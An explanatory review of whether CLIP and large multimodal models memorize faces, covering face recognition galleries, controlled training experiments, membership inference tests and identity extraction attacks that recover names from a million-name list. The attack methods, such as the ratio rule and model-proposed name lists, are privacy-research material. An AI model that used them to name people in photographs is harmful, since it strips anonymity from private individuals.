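# Do large multimodal models act as face recognition databases? Evidence on memorized identities, refusal and unlearning

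## What a face recognition database does, and how a model can come to know faces

Face recognition software compares faces, either to check whether two photographs show the same person or to find out who someone is. People use it to unlock their phones, airlines to board passengers, and police to search mugshots. To identify someone, the software needs a stored set of known faces, called the gallery.

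Large multimodal models, also called vision-language models or multimodal large language models, take images and text together and answer in text. Some can name the person in a photograph, even though they have no gallery of labeled faces to search. Developers train them on pictures from the web, many with names in their captions, and this training can link a face to a name in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Such a link is a memorized identity. Whether many memorized identities amount to a face recognition database matters for privacy because captioned photographs of so many people are online.

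### From a face to a name or "unknown"

Grother (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which benchmarks face recognition systems, describes the usual steps in *Face Recognition*. Software finds the face in a photograph and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two photographs of the same person give similar templates. A comparison function computes a similarity score for two templates, and the system reports the same person if the score reaches a threshold and different people if it doesn't.

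The system's owner chooses the threshold, and the similarity score has no natural unit. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2024 algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm gave it 0.4118, and both scores counted as strong matches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities.

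Face matching, also called verification, means judging whether two photographs show the same person, and it doesn't require a name. Identification means finding out who a pictured person is by using a gallery. NIST defines a gallery as templates plus whatever information the owner has attached to them, such as a name or a note that an unknown person appeared in London on a certain date. The gallery doesn't need to keep the pictures themselves. Rekognition, a service from Amazon's cloud business, extracts a vector from each face and stores only that vector, according to AWS's *IndexFaces*.

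Most face search algorithms repeat one-to-one matching across a gallery, though a significant minority work differently. NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* describes the usual procedure: compute a score for each of the N gallery entries, sort the scores, and return the entries above the threshold. An investigator may set the threshold to zero and look through the top candidates by eye. An airline gate has nobody to review candidates, so it needs a high threshold and an answer of either one person or no one. The method scales well. Grother found that current algorithms, given a photograph of a person in full profile from 2014, could rank that person's single 2004 portrait first, with a high score, in a gallery of 12 million other people.

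### Why strangers are the hard part

Researchers can test identification in two ways. In closed-set identification, every person searched for is in the gallery, so the system only has to rank the right entry first. In open-set identification, the person may be absent, and the right answer may be "unknown". In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) point out that most research used the closed-set version, even though only a fraction of the faces a real system processes are in the gallery.

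A stranger's face always resembles somebody's. The system has to keep the stranger's score low against every single entry, and the difficulty grows with the gallery. If f is the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, about 9.5% of strangers would match someone in a gallery of 100,000. In a gallery of 12 million, practically all of them would, so its owner has to set a much stricter threshold and accept more misses.

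Poor photographs make the choice harder still. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using good mugshots and then degraded the search photographs. The system then recognized fewer than 2% of enrolled people as enrolled, though it still rejected nearly all strangers. They also ran each search through ten separately trained matchers. The ten almost always ranked the same identity first for a clear photograph of an enrolled person, whereas for a clear photograph of a stranger they returned about four different people on average. All of these candidates are wrong, and in police work such an error can, at worst, lead to a wrongful arrest.

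Two easily confused measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of people absent from the data whom a test wrongly classifies as present. "The data" means the gallery in a gallery search and the training data in a test of what a model learned.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of enrolled people and 900 of strangers. It names 90 of the 100 correctly and gives no name for the other ten. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also names 45 strangers. Precision is then 90 out of 135, or 67%. With only 100 strangers and the same false positive rate, it would name five of them, and precision would rise to 95%. Precision therefore depends on the proportion of strangers in the test, and a figure measured on celebrities alone doesn't show how often a system would name a passer-by.

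### How a name attaches to a face in training

CLIP is a family of models trained to score how well a caption fits an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the original, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, and another, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

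Training runs in batches of N pairs, with N set at 32,768. Any picture in the batch could in principle go with any caption, which makes N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. For picture i, with image vector I and caption vector T, the quantity to be minimized is

−log [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

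where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and s is a multiplier that the model learns, capped at 100. The same calculation runs in the other direction, each caption against all pictures, and the training loss is the average of the two.

This procedure can teach a model to link a face with a name, even though no step in it is specific to faces. For example, pictures of an invented politician, Ruth Adler, might appear online with captions such as "Ruth Adler opens the new library". From one such pair, the encoders might learn only that books go with the word "library". Over many pairs, the setting changes from libraries to rallies to television studios, but her face stays in the pictures and her name stays in the captions. An image vector that registers her face and a text vector for her name that points the same way will lower the loss on all of these pairs at once, so the encoders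 can learn the link without anyone labeling a face.

This way of collecting data favors famous people. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 search terms, which included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. They took up to 20,000 pairs per term. A well-known politician's name could therefore be a search term. A private person's photograph could still be included if its caption contained a common word on the list, but nobody was searching for that person, who would probably not appear many times.

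### Scoring a photograph against three names

CLIP can only score names that someone supplies. Each name usually goes in a short sentence, because Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." worked better than the label alone. The model computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each sentence and multiplies it by s. It then exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. The table shows this calculation for two photographs, with invented names and similarities and s = 100.

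| Caption | Similarity, photo of Adler | Probability | Similarity, photo of a stranger | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of Ruth Adler. | 0.30 | 99.3% | 0.21 | 84.4% |
| A photo of Paul Meyer. | 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.19 | 11.4% |
| A photo of Ines Costa. | 0.22 | 0.03% | 0.18 | 4.2% |

For Adler's photograph, the scaled scores are 30, 25 and 22. The top two differ by five, so Adler is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as Meyer. CLIP can pick a celebrity's name from a list in this way, as Radford and colleagues confirmed in a test.

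Adler gets 84% even though the stranger's photograph fits none of the captions well. The probabilities for the three names have to add up to 100%, so one name always comes out on top. This is called closed-set identification. The raw similarity is lower for the stranger, 0.21 against 0.30, so a user who rejected any match below 0.27, for example, would correctly reject the stranger. Ordinary face recognition systems include such a threshold, but here the user has to add it. Otherwise the procedure looks much like a gallery search, except that the entries are typed names and the model's weights link each name to a face.

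### From CLIP to a model that answers in words

Large multimodal models commonly use CLIP or a close relative to read images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical design with three parts. An image encoder named SigLIP-2, which like CLIP learned by scoring captions against pictures, converts the photograph into a grid of vectors. A small connecting network merges each two-by-two block of the grid into one vector of the size that the language model takes as input. The language model then produces the answer. In the preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, the language model receives the image vectors alongside the vectors for words, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. It predicts its answer from both, one piece of a word at a time.

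The Qwen Team first trained only the connecting network, with the other two parts frozen, on 67 billion tokens (units of text or image) of captioned pictures and similar material. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens. Many of the captions came from the web, but another model rewrote them using the original text, which could keep or drop a person's name. The team also collected images of particular things, such as animals and landmarks, and sampled prominent examples more heavily than obscure ones. If it did the same for people, the training data would again favor the famous.

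For such a model to name Ruth Adler from memory, the encoder must give her face a vector distinct from those of other faces, the connecting network must preserve that difference, and the language model must turn it into her name. The link between face and name need not come from the last stage of training, when the parts are joined. Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, tested models whose developers had used only material without personal names at that stage, and these models could still name some celebrities. Caldarella and colleagues attribute this to what the image encoder and the language model had each learned earlier. They consider it an open question how the language model gets from an image vector to a particular name.

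Large multimodal models differ from CLIP in two ways that matter for privacy. First, they need no list of candidates, so a person with no idea who is in a photograph can simply ask. Second, no step in their design compares a similarity score with a threshold. A model can reply that it does not recognize someone, but that reply is also generated text, which training may or may not have made reliable.

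### Four ways to arrive at a name

A correct name is not yet evidence of a memorized identity, because a model can get there by other routes.

A multimodal model may use clues in the picture to identify a person. A name badge, a jersey or a line of text under a television interview can reveal who someone is, and these models read text well. CLIP learned to read without being taught separately, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) links this skill to captions that repeat words visible in the image. Clues can also be indirect, as when a football stadium narrows down who a man in shorts might be.

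A model may compare photographs that the user supplies, which is called face matching. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave models two face images and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether they showed the same person. If a user adds a name to one of the photographs, that photograph is in effect a gallery of one, and a model can name the person in the other without having learned anything about that person beforehand.

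To identify a face, a model with search tools can look for matching pictures on the web or pass the photograph to a face search site such as PimEyes. The search service then holds the stored faces, and the model only relays the results.

Naming a person shows memorization only if the name comes from the model's weights alone. A test therefore has to exclude search tools, reference photographs and clues other than the face. Caldarella and colleagues used text-reading software to find pictures containing the celebrity's written name, and removed 1,171 images from a set of about 25,000. They also replaced the backgrounds with landscapes or plain white. These controls are good but incomplete, because a hairstyle or familiar costume remains in the picture and can still reveal who the person is.

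### Five properties of a face database

Five properties of an ordinary gallery are worth checking for in a model's weights.

The owner of a face recognition gallery can count its entries. The people in it need not be famous, and one photograph of each can be enough. The company Clearview AI, for example, filled its gallery with photographs of ordinary people from the web. No one can extract a list of the people a model has learned to recognize from its weights, so researchers have to test one person at a time, using photographs whose subjects they already know. Such photographs are far easier to find for celebrities, which is enough by itself to skew the evidence toward famous people.

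In a gallery search, the owner can adjust the match threshold to get fewer wrong names but more misses, or the reverse. With a large multimodal model, the user gets a name in a sentence, and a wrong name can read as fluently as a right one.

A face recognition database should reject strangers. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition in open-set identification, requires an unknown face to score low against all gallery entries. The equivalent for a model is to give no name when shown someone it never learned. Checking this requires a separate test with people who are not in the training data, or at least are very unlikely to be.

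AWS's *Managing face collections, faces, and users* describes a single operation in Amazon's service that detects a face, adds it to a collection and returns an identifier for it. Adding a new person to a model's weights takes further training, and how practical that is depends largely on how many photographs the training needs. A user can always supply a labeled photograph with the question, but the model then compares images instead of recalling the person from its weights.

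AWS also provides an operation to delete a person's face vector, after which searches cannot return it. A model has no separate record to delete, because the link between Ruth Adler's face and her name is spread over weights that also serve other purposes. Its developer has to change those weights, then show that the link is gone and the model's other abilities still work. Training the model to decline to identify her face is easier, but it can leave the link intact.

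## Controlled experiments on how many photographs it takes to learn a person

Researchers can't find out how many photographs a model needs to learn a person unless they know how many it was trained on. Companies seldom publish their training data, and public datasets are too large to check by hand. Some researchers have therefore trained models themselves, adding a set number of captioned photographs of some people and none of others.

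An experiment can vary four quantities: the number of different photographs of a person, the number of times each photograph is repeated in training, the size of the whole dataset, and the size of the model. Outside experiments, these tend to change together. A famous person has more photographs online than an unknown one and also more copies of each, so the correlation between fame and memorization is not enough to tell whether the number of different photographs or the number of copies matters.

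### A test for one person at a time

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models in this way and devised the Identity Inference Attack to test them. The attack is a form of identity membership inference, which tests whether a known person's face and name were in a model's training data. The tester needs the person's name, some photographs of them, and a way to query the model, but no access to its weights.

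Suppose the person is Ruth Adler. The tester draws up a list of 1,000 names that includes hers, and 21 caption templates such as "a photo of X" or "X at a gala". Taking one template, the tester has CLIP choose among the 1,000 names for a photograph of Adler, just as it chose among three in the earlier example. After doing the same with up to 30 photographs, the tester takes the name that came first most often. If that name is Ruth Adler, the template counts as a hit. The score S is the number of hits:

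S = Σₙ 1[most frequent top name for template n = real name]

The sum runs over the 21 templates, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold at one successful template, which was enough to classify a person as present in the data.

Even with such a low bar, false positives should be rare, which fits the experimental results, but they may be more common than Hintersdorf and colleagues argue. They put the probability that a model names a stranger correctly by chance on k photographs at only (1/1000)^k, which assumes that the photographs are independent. Thirty pictures of one stranger show the same face, so a model may well give most of them the same arbitrary name. If it settles on one such name per template, the name will be right in 1 case out of 1,000 for a single template, and in at most 2.1% of cases over all 21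 templates.

### From one photograph to 75

For their main experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues used Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 2.8 million image-text pairs whose creators had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". The researchers used face recognition to search the pictures for 530 film and television actors, and kept the 200 with the fewest detections. They added photographs of 100 of these actors, with captions containing their names, and left the other 100 out. They trained 18 CLIP models from scratch, one for each combination of three types of image encoder and six numbers of photographs per person (1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75).

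With 75 photographs per person in training and 30 for the test, the attack detected more than 95% of the people in the training data, with a false positive rate below 1.8%. For the encoder ViT-B/32, it detected about two in three people with ten training photographs each, and 24.9% with only one. The detection rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training photographs, so the first few made the most difference.

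This is strong evidence because the training set is known. The models started with random weights, so they could learn the actors' names only from that set. The actors' fame outside it could not have helped, so a private person with ten similar photographs and captions should be about as easy to learn. The people left out of the set also make it possible to measure false positives directly, which is usually the hardest part.

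The experiment did not separate the number of photographs of a person from the model's total exposure to that person. Training went through the data 50 times, so a model given one photograph of someone processed it 50 times, and a model given 75 processed pictures of that person 3,750 times. The added photographs also came from a search for similar pictures in a larger web dataset, and some may closely resemble the ones used in the test.

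The choice of wrong names may also have inflated the detection rate. They were random combinations of common American first and last names. Most had probably never appeared in training, since the original captions contained no names, whereas the real name of an added actor had. A model might therefore choose the real name for any photograph that looks like a picture of an actor. Testing each added name against other actors' faces would show how much this effect contributes to the detection rate.

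The attack also assumes that the tester already knows who Adler is and wants to find out whether the model can identify Adler too. Identifying an unknown woman from a photograph is harder. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested trying many first and last names for this, but did not test it.

### Fewer than 25 appearances among 400 million

Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested three CLIP models that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They could not choose who was in this dataset, so they searched its captions for names. They found all 507 actors for whom they had enough test photographs. They then searched for 18 European actors whom they expected to be missing, and found ten. After excluding everyone with 300 or more appearances, they had 144 people who were in the data and eight who were not.

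The attack detected at least 69% of the 144 people and none of the eight. With the largest model, ViT-L/14, it detected about 60% of those who appeared 25 to 50 times. Hintersdorf and colleagues report that it still worked for some people who appeared fewer than 25 times. Twenty-five appearances in this dataset is one picture in 16 million.

Eight people are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 30%, a test on eight strangers would still produce no false positives about 6% of the time. Precision is also a poor check, because with roughly 100 correct detections, the test could wrongly flag all eight strangers and still have a precision of about 93%. The eight also differ from most of the others because the researchers chose them for being little known in the English-speaking world.

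The appearance counts are also rough, because a caption can name someone whose face isn't in the picture, and people can appear under other names. The 144 people were spread unevenly over 12 frequency bands, an average of 12 per band, so a figure like three in five depends on a handful of people. The test on LAION-400M supports the finding that a few dozen photographs can be enough in a very large dataset, but it doesn't establish an exact number. It also shows only a correlation, because nobody varied how often these people appeared.

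### What a name alone can reveal

A person who wants to check a model may not want to upload photographs to it. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) proposed a membership test that uses only the person's name. The test starts from a random image and changes it step by step to raise its CLIP similarity to the name. It records the similarity after 1,000 steps, repeats the process 100 times, and computes two features: the average similarity and the spread of the resulting image vectors. Li and colleagues did the same for 50 strings of gibberish, which were almost certainly absent from the training data, and trained four anomaly detectors on the results. The test classifies a person as present in the training data if at least three of the four detectors flag the name as unlike the gibberish.

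The test was run on six of the models from Hintersdorf and colleagues. For a model with the ResNet-50 encoder and one training photograph per person, it found 98% of the people in the training data, with a precision of 86%. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, the figures were 64% and 71%. Increasing the number of photographs per person from one to 75 changed these figures by about one percentage point at most.

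That is odd for a test of whether a model has learned someone's face, given how steeply detection rose with the number of photographs in the original experiment. The test probably detects mainly whether the name occurred in the captions. It never shows the model the person's face, so it can't establish that the model would recognize that face. Li and colleagues report better results than with the Identity Inference Attack, but they gave that attack three photographs per person instead of 30. In their runs, it found only about 40% of the people who were in the training data, and the rate again hardly differed between one training photograph and 75.

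### One photograph many times or many photographs once

In the experiment with actors, people with more photographs also got more exposure. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated these two factors by using 100 invented people, each with a fictional name. An image generator made 100 training pictures and one test picture of each person, and a language model wrote a description of each picture. The researchers then trained Gemma 3, an open large multimodal model from Google, to name the person from either a picture or a description.

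In one version, the model received the same picture of each person for up to 100 rounds. Its accuracy on the new picture rose at first, then fell after about 25 rounds as the model overfitted to the details of the repeated picture. In the other version, it received a different picture of each person in each round. With the same number of exposures, accuracy rose to a high level without the early decline. Training on varied pictures therefore helps a model recognize a person in a new photograph more than repeating one picture does.

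Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that learned a name from text would also give that name when shown a picture, and the reverse. The table gives the accuracy on new material in runs that also taught the model each person's "favorite number", a stand-in for private data.

| Training material | Correct name from a new description | Correct name from a new picture |
|---|---|---|
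| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Pictures | 62–68% | 100% |

The gap is about 65 percentage points from text to pictures and 32 to 38 points in the other direction. Training on more varied material raised accuracy in both forms but did not make the transfer between them more efficient. Still, a model with only a written description of someone could often name that person in a picture, whereas random guessing among 100 names would succeed 1% of the time.

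It is doubtful how far this result applies to faces. The image generator was given a demographic group, gender, age range, clothing, accessory, hairstyle, facial expression and background, but nothing in the sample prompt fixes the shape of the face. A model could learn to associate a name with long red hair, a pink shirt and mountains, which also appeared in the test picture. The experiment is good evidence on repetition and on transfer between text and images, but weaker evidence on recognizing the same face in different clothes.

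The experiments with favorite numbers also matter for privacy. Wen and colleagues taught one model to name people from pictures and, separately, to give the number assigned to each name. When asked for the number directly from a picture, the model was right 65% of the time, although its training had never paired pictures with numbers. A model that can name a face may therefore also connect it to facts it learned under that name. In another experiment, they printed a number on the training pictures but taught the model only the names. After 100 rounds, a statistical test could distinguish the correct number from another person's with a score of about 70%, where 50% is chance. Attempts to make the model state the number almost always failed, so personal data can leave detectable traces in a model even when it can't be retrieved.

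### How many pictures an image generator needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* how many training images of a person an image generator needs before it can produce a recognizable likeness, a number they call the imitation threshold. A controlled experiment would mean training the same generator repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person. They estimated that this would cost $10 million for someone with 100,000 available pictures, so they compared different people within existing generators instead.

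They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians of widely varying fame, searched the training captions for each name, and used face recognition to discard pictures of other people. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions named a person showed that person, which suggests that counts from captions alone, like those for LAION-400M above, can be quite inaccurate. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person with three versions of Stable Diffusion and measured how closely the faces resembled the real ones. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and used an algorithm to find the point at which the average resemblance jumped.

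For versions 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For version 2.1, which had more training data and a different text encoder, it came at 527 and 369. To check the celebrity threshold, Verma and colleagues had 15 people rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities. The ratings matched the threshold's prediction in 82.5% of cases.

These correlations across people support a causal conclusion only if the people are otherwise comparable. Verma and colleagues assume they are, and also that every picture of a person contributes equally. Some of their own cases go against the second assumption. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but is alone in only six of them, and the generator produced poor likenesses of her. Politicians with fewer than 1,000 pictures had about twice as many solo pictures as comparable celebrities, which may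 be why their threshold is lower.

Picture counts can also be too low. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with a good likeness from only 172 pictures, until Verma and colleagues searched for the earlier spelling, Thandie Newton, and found another 12,177. Most of the people who seemed to need few pictures turned out to have other names. This is somewhat reassuring for privacy, but a jump in the average does not guarantee that a model cannot imitate a particular person with few pictures. Verma and colleagues conclude that models cannot imitate anyone with fewer than 200 pictures, which their method does not fully support. The conclusion also applies only to ordinary training on a large dataset. Other methods can teach a generator a specific person from a few pictures.

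The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted the work in December 2025 under a new title, *How Many Images Does It Take?* This version covers four generators and three training datasets, and its thresholds range from 200 to 700 images, compared with 200 to 600 before.

The range is far above the 25 to 50 appearances at which Hintersdorf and colleagues detected most people, but the tasks differ. A generator has to draw the face, whereas CLIP only had to rank the right name above 999 others, given up to 30 photographs of the person. The imitation threshold therefore shouldn't serve as a safe limit for recognition.

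### Larger datasets

A model might retain less about each person as its dataset grows. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) tested a similar idea for objects in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*. They trained two CLIP models on separate sets of image-text pairs. For a caption from the first model's training data, they used each model to find the closest pictures in a third, public collection, and counted how many objects from the original photograph appeared in those pictures. Suppose the caption mentions only a kitchen. If the first model finds pictures with the same kettle and fruit bowl more reliably than the second, it has retained details of that photograph. The second model never saw the photograph, so its results show how much can be guessed from knowing what kitchens usually contain.

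Memorization fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 10 million and then 50 million pairs, but it did not disappear. A small share of the pairs accounted for the strongest effects. The model memorized more when training went through the same data more often. Hiding a random 30% of the words in each caption was the best remedy. At 10 million pairs, the share of photographs for which the first model recovered objects more precisely than the second was 9.1 percentage points larger than the share for which the second was more precise. Hiding words cut this gap to 3.4 points, but it also lowered accuracy on a standard image classification test by about one percentage point.

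Jayaraman and colleagues' method required two specially trained models, so they could not use it to examine models already in use. *Measuring Dejavu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2024) presents ways to measure memorization without retraining. It reports that open models typically memorize less on average than similar models trained on a subset of the same data, which fits the effect of dataset size. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that counting objects misses other things a model may retain, such as visual patterns, and proposes a measure based directly on the model's output vectors. This limitation matters for faces because an object detector may label Ruth Adler simply as a person. *Captured by Captions* also reports reducing memorization without the loss of performance that Jayaraman and colleagues had to accept.

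Researchers have varied dataset size for objects, but the evidence for faces comes from comparing different datasets. In the tests by Hintersdorf and colleagues with the ViT-B/32 encoder, extra test photographs stopped helping much once a person had more than 10 training photographs in the small dataset, or more than 125 in LAION-400M. This suggests that each photograph of a person has less effect in a larger dataset, though the two datasets also differed in content, and the models in training. A larger crawl of the web is also likely to contain more photographs of the same person, which would offset some of this effect.

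### Larger models

Wen and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on their invented people, and the larger models named more of these people correctly. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), an earlier study of models trained on images without captions, also found that memorization grew with model size.

The effect of model size is less clear for names and real faces in CLIP. Hintersdorf and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between smaller and larger models on their small dataset, but with 75 photographs per person nearly everyone was detectable, which left little room for a larger model to do better. On LAION-400M, the detection rate for ViT-L/14 was 11.75% higher than for ViT-B/32 but only 3.6% higher than for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 has nearly the same number of parameters as ViT-B/32 but divides the picture into smaller patches, so much of the apparent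 advantage of size may come from processing the face in finer detail. Audits of released CLIP models also don't clearly show that names are easier to extract from the larger ones.

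## Audits of open models trained on web images

Auditors test models that others have trained, usually on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. They have to infer from the captions who is in the training data, which is imprecise, but their results apply to models that people use.

### The celebrity test of 2021

OpenAI ran an early test of its own model, CLIP. Radford and colleagues gave it about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, and had it choose each person's name from a list. The best version of CLIP was right for 59.2% of the photographs with 100 names on the list, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Random guessing would be right for 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

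Radford and colleagues noted that CLIP was worse at recognizing celebrities than commercial systems such as Google's. They still found the result remarkable because nobody had trained CLIP for the task. They also predicted that as models improved, they would need fewer photographs of a person to link the face to a name.

The 2021 figures probably understate what CLIP could do. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) tested a smaller version of OpenAI's CLIP on photographs of 500 celebrities, and it picked the right name from all 500 for 88.7% of the photographs. They averaged four captions per name and subtracted the average picture vector and the average text vector before comparing pictures with names, which removes a constant offset between pictures and texts. The celebrities and photographs also differed from those used in 2021, so the method may not explain all of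 the improvement. Two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP, reached 70.1% and 47.0%.

Rubab and colleagues also took half of the test celebrities' names off the list, so the right answer for those people was "nobody on the list". With a threshold at which only 1% of the photographs of unlisted people were wrongly matched to a listed name, CLIP correctly named the person in 55.5% of the photographs of listed people, though this figure varied a lot between random splits of the data. With a threshold that allowed 10% wrong matches, it correctly named 83.7%. CLIP can therefore reject unlisted people as well as name listed ones if the user adds a threshold. However, the unlisted people were also celebrities, and CLIP may link their faces to their own names, which could make them easier to reject than an unknown passer-by.

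### One name out of a million

Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, studied identity extraction, which means obtaining an unknown person's name from a model, given only photographs. The identity inference attack of Hintersdorf and colleagues requires the tester to know the name already. Identity extraction is much easier with a list of 500 names that is sure to contain the right one. Webster and Furon used a list of about one million names.

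Webster and Furon took their photographs from the celebrity dataset described in *VGGFace2* (2017). It has 80 to 843 pictures of each person, 363 on average, all from Google Image Search. They used about 8,000 of these people, roughly a quarter of them non-white. They added about a million other names to these 8,000, using the titles of English Wikipedia's pages on living people.

The models came from the OpenCLIP project, and most were trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs. Webster and Furon searched its captions for the 8,000 names. They counted a person as present in the training data if the name appeared more than ten times. By this rule, about 7,000 people were present and 1,000 were absent. Some of the "absent" people may have appeared in up to ten captions.

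The attack needs only the similarity scores that CLIP returns. It scores the photographs of one person against every name on the list and records how often each name comes first. Call this frequency f(n) for a name n. The simple rule is to accept the most frequent name if its frequency exceeds a threshold. Webster and Furon noticed that wrong answers tended to occur when several names competed, often names that shared a first or last name. Their own rule therefore compares the most frequent name, n₁, with the runner-up, n₂, and accepts n₁ only if

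f(n₁) / f(n₂) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. Otherwise the attack gives no name.

Suppose "Ruth Adler" comes first 40% of the time for one woman's photographs and the next most common name does so 4% of the time, a ratio of 10. For another woman, "Ruth Adler" also comes first 40% of the time, but "Ruth Sadler" does so 32% of the time, a ratio of 1.25. The simple rule gives the same result for both women. With τ set at 3, the ratio rule returns "Ruth Adler" for the first woman and no name for the second.

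The table shows the share of people for whom this rule produced a name when the threshold was strict enough that 99.5% or 95% of the names were correct. "All" means all of a person's photographs in the dataset. DataComp is a training set with blurred faces.

| Model | Training data | 99.5% precision, all photos | 99.5% precision, 10 photos | 95% precision, all photos | 95% precision, 10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
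| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 32.5% | 18.7% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 23.2% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 34.2% |
| EVA-14 | LAION-2B | 21.8% | 0.03% | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION-2B | 15.9% | 1.4% | 41.8% | 34.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 0.7% | 0.6% | 38.6% | 30.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp | 16.5% | 5.1% | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 1.9% | 1.0% | 24.9% | 13.2% |

The attack extracted about 2,600 people, a third of the identities, from the most exposed model, ViT-G/14, with at most one error in 200. It picked their names out of a million, and for many other people it returned no name instead of a wrong one. This is the strongest evidence so far that a released model can work like a gallery for thousands of people.

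The other models yielded far fewer names at this precision, and Webster and Furon saw no clear relation between model size and the number of names. For example, ViT-B/32, the smallest model in the table, yielded far more names than ViT-H/14.

The differences at 99.5% precision are probably smaller than they look. If two of a model's 50 most confident answers are wrong, it can reach that level only by making no other errors in its top 400 answers. Two mislabeled people in the dataset could have this effect. A few early errors matter much less at 95% precision, where the five models trained on LAION-2B lie between 38.6% and 47.4%. The smallest model is in the middle of that range, so these figures don't show a clear effect of size either.

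The ratio rule also helped mainly at the strictest setting. For ConvNeXt-XXL with all photographs, it raised the share of names extracted at 99.5% precision from 0.7% to 15.9%. At 95% precision, the two rules performed about equally. With ten photographs, the ratio rule had no consistent advantage, because ten photographs give only a rough estimate of how often each name comes first.

The list always contained the person's real name, which made the test easier than identifying a stranger in the street. Few private individuals have a Wikipedia page, so a list of names taken from Wikipedia would usually not include theirs.

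### What a positive result is worth

Webster and Furon also ran a membership test like that of Hintersdorf and colleagues. For ViT-G/14, with ten photographs per person and the full list of wrong names, the test detected 60.8% of the people who were present, with a false positive rate of 1%. With the original settings, which include only 999 wrong names, it detected 55.4%. At a false positive rate of 0.25%, it detected 34.6% with the full list and 16.7% with the original settings.

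Webster and Furon attribute the improvement to the greater variety of names. If nearly all the wrong names on a short list sound American, the model may pick a Korean actor's real name, for example, only because it is the one name that fits the actor's appearance. The test would then wrongly count the actor as someone the model had learned.

As in a gallery search, precision depends on the mix of people tested. Suppose someone runs the test on 10,000 people, of whom one in a hundred is in the training data. Of the 100 people present, the test detects about 61. Of the 9,900 absent, it wrongly reports 99. The share of positive results that are right is

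0.01 × 0.608 / (0.01 × 0.608 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 38%

so a person who tests positive is more likely to be absent from the data than present. At the stricter setting, with 34.6% detected and 0.25% false positives, the share rises to about 58%, but the test then misses nearly two thirds of the people who are present.

In Webster and Furon's sample, about seven people counted as present for each one absent. At that ratio, the same test would be right in 99.8% of positive cases. The extraction attack's high precision was also measured on this sample. Among people photographed at random in a city, the proportion absent would probably be much higher, and precision would fall unless the attacker raised the threshold.

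The false positive rates are rough estimates. With about 1,000 people in the "absent" group, a rate of 1% corresponds to ten people and a rate of 0.25% to two or three. Some of these may not be errors, because the group could include people with up to ten captions.

### When a model proposes the names

An attacker without a suitable list can have a model write one. Webster and Furon tried this in two ways on 4,000 of the celebrities.

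One way uses a language model that cannot process images, Mistral-7B, and trains it separately for each person. The language model writes a batch of captions, and CLIP scores each caption C against each photograph X of the person. A standard reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE, then makes captions with high scores more likely. Over 50 rounds, this raises the expected total score

E [ Σ_X M(X, C) ]

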